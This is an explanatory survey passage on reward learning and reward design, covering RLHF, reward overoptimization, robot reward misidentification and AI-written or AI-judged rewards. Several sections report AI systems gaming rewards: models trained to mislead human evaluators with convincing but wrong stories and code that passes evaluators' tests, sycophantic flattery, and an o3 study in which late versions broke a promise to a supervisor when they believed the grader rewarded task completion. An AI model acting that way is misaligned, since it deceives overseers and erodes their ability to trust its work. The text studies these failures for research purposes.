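The trained story model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all the tests evaluators wrote. One such program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few outputs themselves can be misled in the same way.

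In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the story experiments. The training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not shown the story, so it could respond only to how plausible an argument sounded. When they ran the original code themselves, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

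Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human study. With the newer model and the stories cut again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the predicted reward rose, so the missing text may not fully explain the earlier result.

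Wen's group replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many companies also cut long inputs, and that withholding the story is realistic because people with limited time cannot check a long text either.

The two sets of results are compatible, because training rewards a model for arguing well when the facts can't be checked and for being right when they can. Wen and colleagues' extra test supports this, since a model they trained directly on correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often. Their main experiment shows that training can make a model better at fooling real people, but its percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

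*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In the paper's test about selling products, the training also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including weasel words and unverified claims.

People may also approve of bad behavior that they can see clearly. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it extremely sycophantic. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful". *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which preference data lead to this kind of drift. White lines would not help here, because the user can already see the flattery and may like it.

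### What the evaluator or the program cannot see

Motor effort, which viewers cannot see, causes a failure that is harder to notice. If the network's input includes the torques, the network will still assign them some value. When vigorous clips also tend to be good ones, it may learn to reward effort that an engineer would want to penalise.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) avoided this by leaving the agent's actions out of the reward's input. They had also tried including them but saw no significant improvement. However, a reward with no information about effort cannot discourage effort. More comparisons would not reveal this problem, but a record of the torques would show it immediately. The simplest remedy is to add a hand-written penalty to the learned reward, which again requires choosing a weight, but only for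 one term.

A learned reward can fail when its input leaves out something the evaluator can see. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to feed a person with a spoon. When they removed information about the food from the learned reward's input, the success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time, so the robot could do the task without that information, but the network needed it to learn the right reward.

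### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In their main experiment, Tien and colleagues gave the network all the information it needed and 52,326 comparisons. A program labeled the comparisons using the true reward, so the labels contained no human mistakes.

| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
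| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most of the clips. The true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth. The network instead learned to reward a lower signed difference, which becomes negative once the spoon has passed the mouth:

| Position of the spoon | Distance | Signed difference |
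|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | 10 | 10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind it | 10 | −10 |

Both measures score the spoon higher at the mouth than at a point in front of it, so they agree on nearly all the clips. But the robot got even more reward by moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

An arm trained on the learned reward was supposed to touch a target, but it folded up and spun. The learned reward gave this behaviour 45.0 points on average, compared with 3.4 for an arm trained on the true reward. Under the true reward, the spinning arm scored −42.7 and the other arm −5.6. In the clips, fast joint movement had coincided with high reward slightly more often than not, and the arm spun far faster than in any clip.

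*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares this kind of error to one that agents made in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right during training, and agents learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

Reward networks that were more accurate on held-back comparisons did not reliably produce better behaviour. Some of Tien and colleagues' networks reached 99.5% accuracy but led to worse behaviour than others at 98.5%. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the behaviour of the robot arm that had to touch a target. It did not help with the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the task depends on.

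The researchers tried to improve the robot's itch scratching with more comparisons, a larger network and fewer irrelevant inputs, but none of these worked. The robot improved greatly only after they added an input that recorded whether it had just performed a proper scratch. Someone had to define a proper scratch by hand, although learning from comparisons was supposed to make such definitions unnecessary.

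These tests are harsh in one respect, because all the comparisons in the main experiment came before training. A person judging attempts during training would quickly rate one poorly if they saw the spoon heading behind someone's head.

### Training that leaves the data behind

Ibarz and colleagues tested how much these later corrections matter. They trained agents on nine Atari games, using comparisons and an expert player's demonstrations. They then took the learned reward from each game's most successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

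The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though a finished reward should be easier to learn from than one that is still changing. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where its predicted reward rose dramatically during training while its game score collapsed.

The earlier failure in *Pong* was easier to explain because all the comparisons there showed an untrained player. Here the rewards were learned from up to 6,800 comparisons spread over a whole successful run. The new agents probably explored differently and found loopholes that the original agents never reached. When the comparisons continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw occasional temporary drops in score but no lasting exploitation. However, most of the answers came from a program that knew the game's score, and an agent cannot fool such a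 program with a misleading camera angle.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between pairs of texts, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models.

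One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. To measure how far this moves the model from its starting point, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical policies and grows as they become more different. Writing d for its square root, they found

true reward gained = d × (α − βd)

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and then falls. Taking α = 1 and β = 0.25 to keep the arithmetic simple:

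| Answers to choose from | d | True reward gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is then about as good as choosing from 6, although the predicted reward is much higher. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted best was

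true reward gained = d × (α − β log d)

Here the gain also rises and then falls as d grows, but more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, so removing the separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

More comparisons raised the true reward and reduced the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A larger language model did not exploit the learned reward more than a smaller one. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable agents can suddenly start to exploit a written reward, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two sizes of one model.

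Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons to the formula. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence, the gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Allowing the policy to move further helps until K reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the highest possible gain by only about 41%. In experiments with language models, this rule explained 97–99% of the variation. The theory assumes that the pairs are chosen in advance, without any knowledge of which answers are good. It therefore does not cover collecting comparisons of the agent's behavior as it learns, which is how Ibarz and colleagues closed the loopholes.

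A common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had about the same effect on the true reward as stopping early. Tien and colleagues tried a penalty for moving away from the data, and their robot did even worse because it found a way to exploit the penalty too. Fresh comparisons are the better remedy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work in which repeatedly retraining the reward on new feedback slowed the decline, but each round helped less.

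### Evaluators who disagree or change their minds

In Wen and colleagues' programming study, different people's judgements correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with the truth (0.49). Agreement among evaluators therefore does not show that they are right.

The usual fit cannot distinguish disagreement among evaluators from indifference. Suppose 60% of evaluators strongly prefer a fast hop and 40% strongly prefer a high one. The fitted difference between the two clips is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41, the same as if every evaluator slightly preferred the fast hop. An agent that maximises this reward will hop fast, and 40% of the evaluators will dislike the result.

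Evaluators may also answer a different question from the one the designer intended. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Ibarz and colleagues' evaluator marked clips down when the player died, though the game does not subtract points for this. Human evaluators also preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They probably meant this as encouragement, but it trapped agents in repetitive movements that led nowhere.

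Tien and colleagues simulated several kinds of unreliable answers, including randomly reversing one answer in ten. The behaviour became much worse, even though the learned reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high.

Showing a person the same pair twice, some days apart, reveals how often they change their mind, and showing it to two people reveals how often they disagree. Asking people to confirm their earlier answers is probably less useful, because they may not notice if somebody has swapped their choice for the one they rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) examines this tendency, called choice blindness, in feedback. If the disagreement is about what matters, clearer instructions or a separate reward for each quality will help more than extra answers.

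### Models that try to please the grader

A language model may also behave well only because it expects good behaviour to score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research looked for this in OpenAI's language model o3. They used versions saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

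The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other's described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by using a certain editing tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

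| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any of the documents, the late version broke the promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table. Its honesty came to depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted than on what it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted.

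The researchers also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on, though the increase was clear in some sets and uncertain in others. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders.

The invented documents described an automatic grader of code, so applying the result to rewards learned from human comparisons is an extrapolation, though it seems reasonable because a learned reward is also a grader. A language model can have this problem because it has read about how people train language models, but the Hopper cannot, since none of its eleven numbers contains information about an evaluator.

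More comparisons may not correct a model of this kind, because if it accurately predicts the grader's judgments, it earns the same reward as a model that does what its developers intend. The two behave differently only when the grader is absent or mistaken, or when somebody changes what the first model believes about the grader.

### A routine for checking

Four checks together catch most of these failures. The easiest is to test the reward on human comparisons held back from training. A reward that fails this test is certainly bad, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is good. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers already distinguish a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set from the performance of the policy trained on it.

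Watching the clips with the highest predicted reward is more revealing, because training will produce more behaviour like them. It also helps to compare them with an attempt known to be good. For example, seeing Tien and colleagues' spinning arm next to one that did the task properly makes the error immediately obvious.

An independent measure should use information that neither the evaluator nor the learned reward had, such as a count of completed flips, the energy used, a second camera or a larger set of tests. Where a true score exists, it can be plotted against the learned reward, as Ibarz and colleagues did for many stretches of play. If the learned reward is good, the points fall close to a straight line. In *Qbert*, the reward learned from human answers did not capture small differences within short clips but matched the score well over 1,000 steps, so checking both lengths is useful.

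Late in training, people should compare new clips with clips from an earlier version of the policy. If the learned reward scores the new clips 2 points higher, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will prefer them 88% of the time. If people prefer them only 55% of the time, the agent has started to exploit the reward. The designer should then add the new comparisons to the training data and refit the reward, or go back to the earlier policy.

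| Failure | Held-back comparisons | Highest-scoring clips | Independent measure | Fresh comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator fooled | No | Only with a better view | Yes | Only with a better view |
| Something invisible matters | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong feature learned | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policy beyond the data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluators disagree | If two people answer each pair | No | Sometimes | If two people answer each pair |
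| Model pleases the grader | No | No | Only if the model does not expect it | No |

For language models, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements along with safety tests, prompts designed to cause failures, and checks on whether the model's confidence is justified.

### When judging stops being easy

The argument for using human comparisons began with tasks that people can judge at a glance, and it is still strong for those tasks. If the learned reward relies on a misleading feature or has a loophole, new comparisons can correct it, as long as the evaluator recognises the bad behaviour.

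Wen and colleagues' evaluators misjudged 31% of programs even before the model was trained on approval, though they had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. They were wrong on more than 40% of the story questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Success in these tasks was easier to define than to judge, because each program came with an average of 34 tests and the stories came with an answer key. A designer who has such tests should use them as the reward, but hold some back to check whether the model has learned only to pass the others.

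Many tasks, such as writing a long research report or finding every security flaw in a large program, have no answer key and are also hard to judge. People can still say which of two attempts looks better, and a network can learn to predict their answers. But the resulting reward measures how good the work looks to someone with limited time, and collecting more answers of the same kind only makes that measurement more precise. Improving the reward requires letting evaluators see more of what matters, for example by giving them more time, better tools or help from another AI model, though that model will make errors of its own.

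## Having an AI model write the reward or judge the behaviour

A language model can now turn a short description of a task into reward code that runs. This alone doesn't replace judgments like the comparisons of 900 pairs of clips used for the backflip, because a model can write many plausible rewards for the same task, and something still has to decide which of them is good.

### Writing, training and rewriting

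Most systems of this kind follow a loop that Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in *Eureka* (2023):

1. OpenAI's model GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward programs.
2. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each program that runs.
3. A task metric, such as the share of attempts that succeed, scores each policy.
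4. The system keeps the best reward and tells GPT-4 how the metric and each term of that reward changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 revised versions.

Eureka writes 16 rewards in each of five rounds and repeats the whole search five times, so it can try up to 400 rewards for one task. Writing many at once protects against bugs. If each program independently had a 50% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash in only about one round in 65,000. The record of separate reward terms helps GPT-4 identify, for example, a term that the agent never learned to earn. Without this record, the average score on one set of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

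Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because in their detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29. The researchers used training settings that other people had tuned for the human rewards, which favoured the experts, but Eureka had the advantage of selecting among hundreds of rewards using the same metric that decided the final result.

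Eureka's rewards often had little correlation with the human ones, and a few that were negatively correlated with them trained better policies than the human rewards did. When Eureka started from a human reward, it improved that reward in every task tested, whether the original was good or bad. Ma and colleagues suspect that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. This fits the food-and-water study, where over half of the experts got the four numbers wrong.

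A single round shows how much the loop depends on training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, describes a run of Eureka in which a simulated arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, with terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred on it. All eight passed the automatic checks that the code runs and returns sensible numbers. After a million training steps on each, the best reward produced a policy that pressed the button in 89% of attempts, while the worst produced a policy that never pressed it.

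The language model therefore designs rewards by trial and error, much as people do, but it can try many more of them. Kang and colleagues had to train a policy on each of their three definitions of spin to find out which one worked, and the language model's rewards had to be tested the same way.

### Six methods and thirty design choices

Many groups have since proposed improvements to Eureka. *RF-Agent* (2026), for instance, organises the rewards tried so far into a tree, so that the language model can return to an earlier branch instead of always revising the best reward from the latest round. It reports better results than earlier methods on 17 tasks. Such results are hard to compare across papers, because each paper uses its own language model, training algorithm and tasks.

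In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that runs these methods under the same conditions. The paper compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks, including pressing buttons, feeding a person and making a humanoid walk. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth, CARD, trained four.

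A method called REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the humanoid tasks. It keeps several separate populations of rewards and combines promising ones, whereas Eureka keeps only the best one. No other method, including RF-Agent, consistently beat the rest by more than the statistical uncertainty, though BIRD ran RF-Agent for 5 rounds instead of the 11 in its original setup.

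The researchers also switched 30 design choices on one at a time, using three of the methods and nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last version;
- giving the language model a summary of the training results;
- ranking rewards by whether the policy succeeded at the task;
- letting the language model see the last four turns of the conversation.

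Many ideas that seemed sensible had no clear benefit, including giving the model tips on reward design, showing it the simulator's source code, and asking a vision model for repeated judgements. The effects varied a lot between tasks, so some of these ideas may help in particular settings.

The researchers then added five simple choices to RDA, after trying 24 combinations on four tasks. The two resulting methods ranked first and second overall, even with those four tasks excluded. The search was so small that somebody could probably find a better combination easily.

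BIRD also measured whether the rewards became more like the ones people had written for these tasks. They started much closer to the human-written rewards than random rewards were, but over five rounds they mostly stayed at the same distance or moved slightly away. Rewards closer to the human-written ones didn't train better policies either. Several quite different formulas can apparently teach the same behaviour, so a designer doesn't have to find one correct reward, and the hard part is recognising when a reward has taught the wrong behaviour.

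### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of BIRD's researchers rated 257 video clips to see whether high scores meant good behaviour. They did not know which method had produced each clip. They judged completion (whether the robot had done the task) and naturalness (whether it had done so in the way they expected). The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

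| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arm tasks (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies, such as the Hopper (MuJoCo) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Helping a patient (Assistax) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations probably have opposite causes. On the humanoid tasks, people's ratings were much lower than the scores from the reference reward supplied with the benchmark, because the robots flailed in ways that did not look like walking or crawling. Nine of the 67 humanoid clips earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural.

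The researchers wrote two simple control programs by hand to check whether the reference reward was at fault. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies. The reference reward for walking combines terms for upright posture, a speed near 1 metre per second and low effort. Like the Hopper's reward, it has no term for gait, and a humanoid has many more ways than a one-legged robot to earn such a reward.

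On the patient-care tasks, people rated the behaviour higher than the benchmark did, and they were probably wrong. The robot reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place, and viewers couldn't see how hard it pressed. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward while pressing on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons at one point, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

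The study is small, and both raters knew the tasks and the study's purpose well. They agreed closely about completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less about naturalness (0.54), so the correlations for each group of tasks are rough. The examples don't depend on precise ratings, since few people would accept a humanoid that walks by rocking in place or a carer that presses with 3 kilonewtons.

### What picks the winner

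Ma and colleagues state the goal of reward design as a formula:

best reward = the R that maximises F(policy trained on R)

Here R is a reward and F is the task metric. The language model searches for R, but somebody has to supply F. In BIRD, for example, Eureka and similar methods picked the winning reward on three of the four groups of tasks by how well its policy scored under a reference reward. A person had already written that reference reward, and the language model didn't see its formula.

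F can be much easier to write than R, so the method isn't circular. For a backflip, F could count the full backward turns in eight seconds that end with the Hopper upright on its foot. An untrained robot would always score 0, but F only has to score finished policies, and the language model can write the rewards that guide the robot towards its first flip. The method therefore helps a lot when a designer can check for success but can't reward the steps towards it. It helps much less if the designer wants an elegant flip, because F counts elegant and ugly flips equally.

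Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the metric may not match what people want. In one test, they replaced it with a person who watched a humanoid run and described in words what to change. Twenty people compared the resulting runner with one from the ordinary search, which used speed as its metric. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human feedback. It was slower but had a steadier gait, which the speed metric did not reward.

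Other methods also replace the metric with an evaluator:

| Method | What picks the best reward | What somebody must define |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, RF-Agent | A task metric | Success, as a formula |
| REvolve, original version | People's comparisons of videos | What the people should look for |
| A system for the racing game Gran Turismo | A language model's comparisons of written descriptions of clips | The task, in words |
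| RDA | A vision model's rating of each part of the task | The task, in words |

The last three again learn from an evaluator. They still produce code that a person can read, but its quality depends on whether the evaluator notices what matters. BIRD tested REvolve with a metric instead of people, so its good results there don't show how well REvolve works with human evaluators.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) introduced RDA, which shows what an evaluator can add. In one task, a humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. The humanoid trained with Eureka threw the package, which still counted as success because the metric only checked where the package ended up.

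RDA uses OpenAI's GPT-5, which can interpret images. The model divides the instruction into smaller steps, rates a video of each trained policy on every step from 0 to 1, and explains the ratings. In an early round, the robot leaned on the package with its torso. GPT-5 noticed this and changed the reward for moving the package to

forward reward = forward movement of the package × smaller of (left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

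If either hand is off the package, the smaller value is 0 and the robot gets no reward for pushing. The robot had already succeeded at the task after the first rounds, but its alignment score, which measures how well it followed the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Eureka scored 0.28.

Another vision model, GPT-4.1, gave those alignment scores. A system that improves its rewards using one OpenAI model's judgement might score well with another because the two share blind spots. The change from throwing to pushing is easy to see, so it is probably real. But BIRD found RDA less consistent on humanoid and patient-care tasks, and its human raters thought no method reliably achieved both success and natural movement there.

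Judging may also become harder as policies improve. In BIRD, Claude Opus 5 was about as close to the benchmark score as people were for poor and middling clips. For the best clips, people were off by about 0.23 on average and the model by 0.42. If this holds more widely, a search guided by such a model will easily discard bad rewards but have difficulty choosing among good ones. The video also has to show the relevant event. In some of BIRD's clips, the camera angle hid it, and the model gave a score anyway until people noticed the problem and rendered the clips again.

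### Scores straight from the video

A vision model can also supply the reward directly, without reward code. This is most attractive for real robots, which have no simulator to report, for example, whether a drawer is open.

For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch a video of an attempt and rate it from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Most recordings of robots show successes, so the researchers turned some of these into examples of failure. They paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with a different instruction, such as putting it on a shelf, or they cut the video off before the robot had finished.

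On 2,831 test videos, the larger of their two models was off by 0.67 points on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model specialised for robots, by 0.91. The researchers then used two of these models as the reward for a real arm and counted successes in 20 attempts:

| Source of the reward | Moves a toy monkey onto a towel | Opens a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
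| Person who marks success or failure | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

A fairly small difference in average error went with a large difference in what the robot learned. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only two tasks and 20 attempts each, but the person's judgements were clearly the best reward for the first task.

Newer models may need less special training. *D&A* (2026) reports that a leading vision model asked only for a score mostly detects success and misses partial progress. The scoring works better when the model first describes what happens in the video and writes down what complete success would look like. With these instructions alone, general models matched or beat models trained specially for the job.

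*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far, comparing 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best evaluators were good at ranking whole attempts. Given several attempts at a task, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and two others picked the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would have been right less than half the time.

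They were much worse at following an attempt from moment to moment. When GPT-6.1 Sol watched a whole video, it reported only 24% of the setbacks, and 74% of its reports were correct. When it compared two frames at a time, it reported 36% of the setbacks, but about two thirds of its reports were false alarms. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the shelf, and two of the nine evaluators shown gave a higher score at the end than before the fall.

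Part of the reason is that progress usually increases with time. A common test checks whether an evaluator gives higher scores to later frames of successful attempts, but Liang and colleagues point out that an evaluator that only measured elapsed time would pass it perfectly. They also found that most models score a dropped object as a setback, but score an object placed neatly in the wrong box as progress unless they check the instruction. When the camera showed nothing relevant, most models that compared pairs of frames still reported progress, and none of the 27 models had an output for cases where progress couldn't be judged.

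### The wrong drawer

Mistakes of this kind matter more once a robot trains on them. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that scores images of each attempt. They also trained it on the simulator's own record of how far the correct drawer had opened:

| Reward | Opens the middle drawer | Fails and opens the upper drawer |
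|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |

On a real robot arm, policies trained on Robometer in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 24% of attempts, up from 8% before training. Someone who watched only the success rate would have thought that training was going well. The warning sign that Gao, Schulman and Hilton describe, a true reward that rises and then falls, would not have appeared either.

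Robometer also passed the usual test of accuracy. Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained robot's attempts, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most of the failures the robot achieved very little, which is easy to recognise. When the robot failed by using the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy when there is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

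new frequency of an outcome ∝ old frequency × exp(reward ÷ β)

A larger β means a stronger penalty. As an illustration, suppose β is 0.5 and Robometer gives 0.8 to a success, 0.75 to a wrong drawer and 0.2 to any other failure:

| Outcome | Before | Reward | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer | 17% | 0.8 | 34% |
| Upper drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.2 | 41% |

Although success has the highest reward, attempts that use the wrong drawer still become much more common, because they mostly replace failures that score far lower. The reward therefore has to rank the right behaviour first and also put each kind of mistake below the average score of the attempts it could replace.

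A designer can check this before training by scoring the starting policy's attempts and averaging the scores for each kind of outcome. On a second task, stacking cubes, the researchers used this check to predict which of three arrangements would cause trouble. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%, with no such rise in the other two. The check works only for mistakes that somebody has thought to look for.

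They also fixed this problem by rendering the images again before scoring an attempt, with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place. Opening the upper drawer then didn't show in the images and earned no reward. Success rose to 31.3%, and the rate of opening wrong drawers stayed at 16.0%, about the same as with the simulator's record. This fix would not stop a robot from damaging things the instruction doesn't mention, because the damage wouldn't appear in the images used for scoring.

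### Checkable answers and rubrics

The same choice arises in training language models. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sorts their rewards into three groups: reward models fitted to preferences, rules that a program can check, and judgements by another language model.

Checkable rules are the simplest source of reward. In mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, and in programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. According to the survey, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, made this approach popular. The approach rewards only the result, so nobody has to define good reasoning. Relying on chance for the first success is also less of a problem than for a robot that starts from nothing, because a trained language model already gets some answers right.

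A rule of this kind can reward bad work if it checks too little of it. A model can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning, and Wen and colleagues' model learned to write programs that passed a few easy tests but failed most of the others.

Many answers have no key, and for these a designer can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model applies one by one. For a summary of a medical trial, a rubric might be

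score = 3 × (main result correct) + 2 × (main side effect mentioned) − 2 × (number of unsupported claims)

Each question is easier to answer consistently than "is this a good summary?", and a person can read the list and object to it. But the list is still a written reward, with words instead of sensor readings. An unreadable summary can meet every criterion, because none of them covers clarity. The weights are also as hard to choose as Roy's were. In this example, a summary with the right result and one invented claim scores 1, while one that gets the result wrong but mentions the side effect scores 2. As with any written reward, a designer can find such problems by comparing the rubric's scores with people's choices.

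### Choosing a method

If a program can check whether a finished attempt succeeded, the designer should start with that check. A language model can then write rewards that help the agent pass it, and the designer can use the check to pick the best one. The main drawback is the amount of computing required. In BIRD, a search for a humanoid reward took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The designer should also watch the policies trained with the winning rewards and measure anything a viewer can't see, such as contact force, since a policy can pass the check and still do harm.

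If success depends on how the movement looks, human comparisons are still the better source of reward. The 2017 backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, so using a model as the judge would save little labour for a single behaviour. People can also choose among policies trained on rewards that a language model wrote. If ten of them can do a backflip, finding the most elegant takes only nine comparisons, as long as the person's answers are consistent. This works only if at least one of the ten is good, whereas comparisons made during training can improve the flip itself.

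A model's judgement is most useful when there are too many attempts for people to watch, but how far to trust it depends on how its score is used. Liang and colleagues argue that the harder a policy optimises against a reward, the more accurate the reward has to be. The best current models are accurate enough to pick the better of several attempts or to remove bad recordings from a training set, where a mistake affects one attempt at a time. None of the 27 they tested was reliable enough to reward a robot at every moment, because the robot would learn to repeat the mistakes that score well. A designer who has to use one this way should first collect a few hundred human comparisons, including pairs in which the robot does the right thing to the wrong object, and check how often the model agrees with them.
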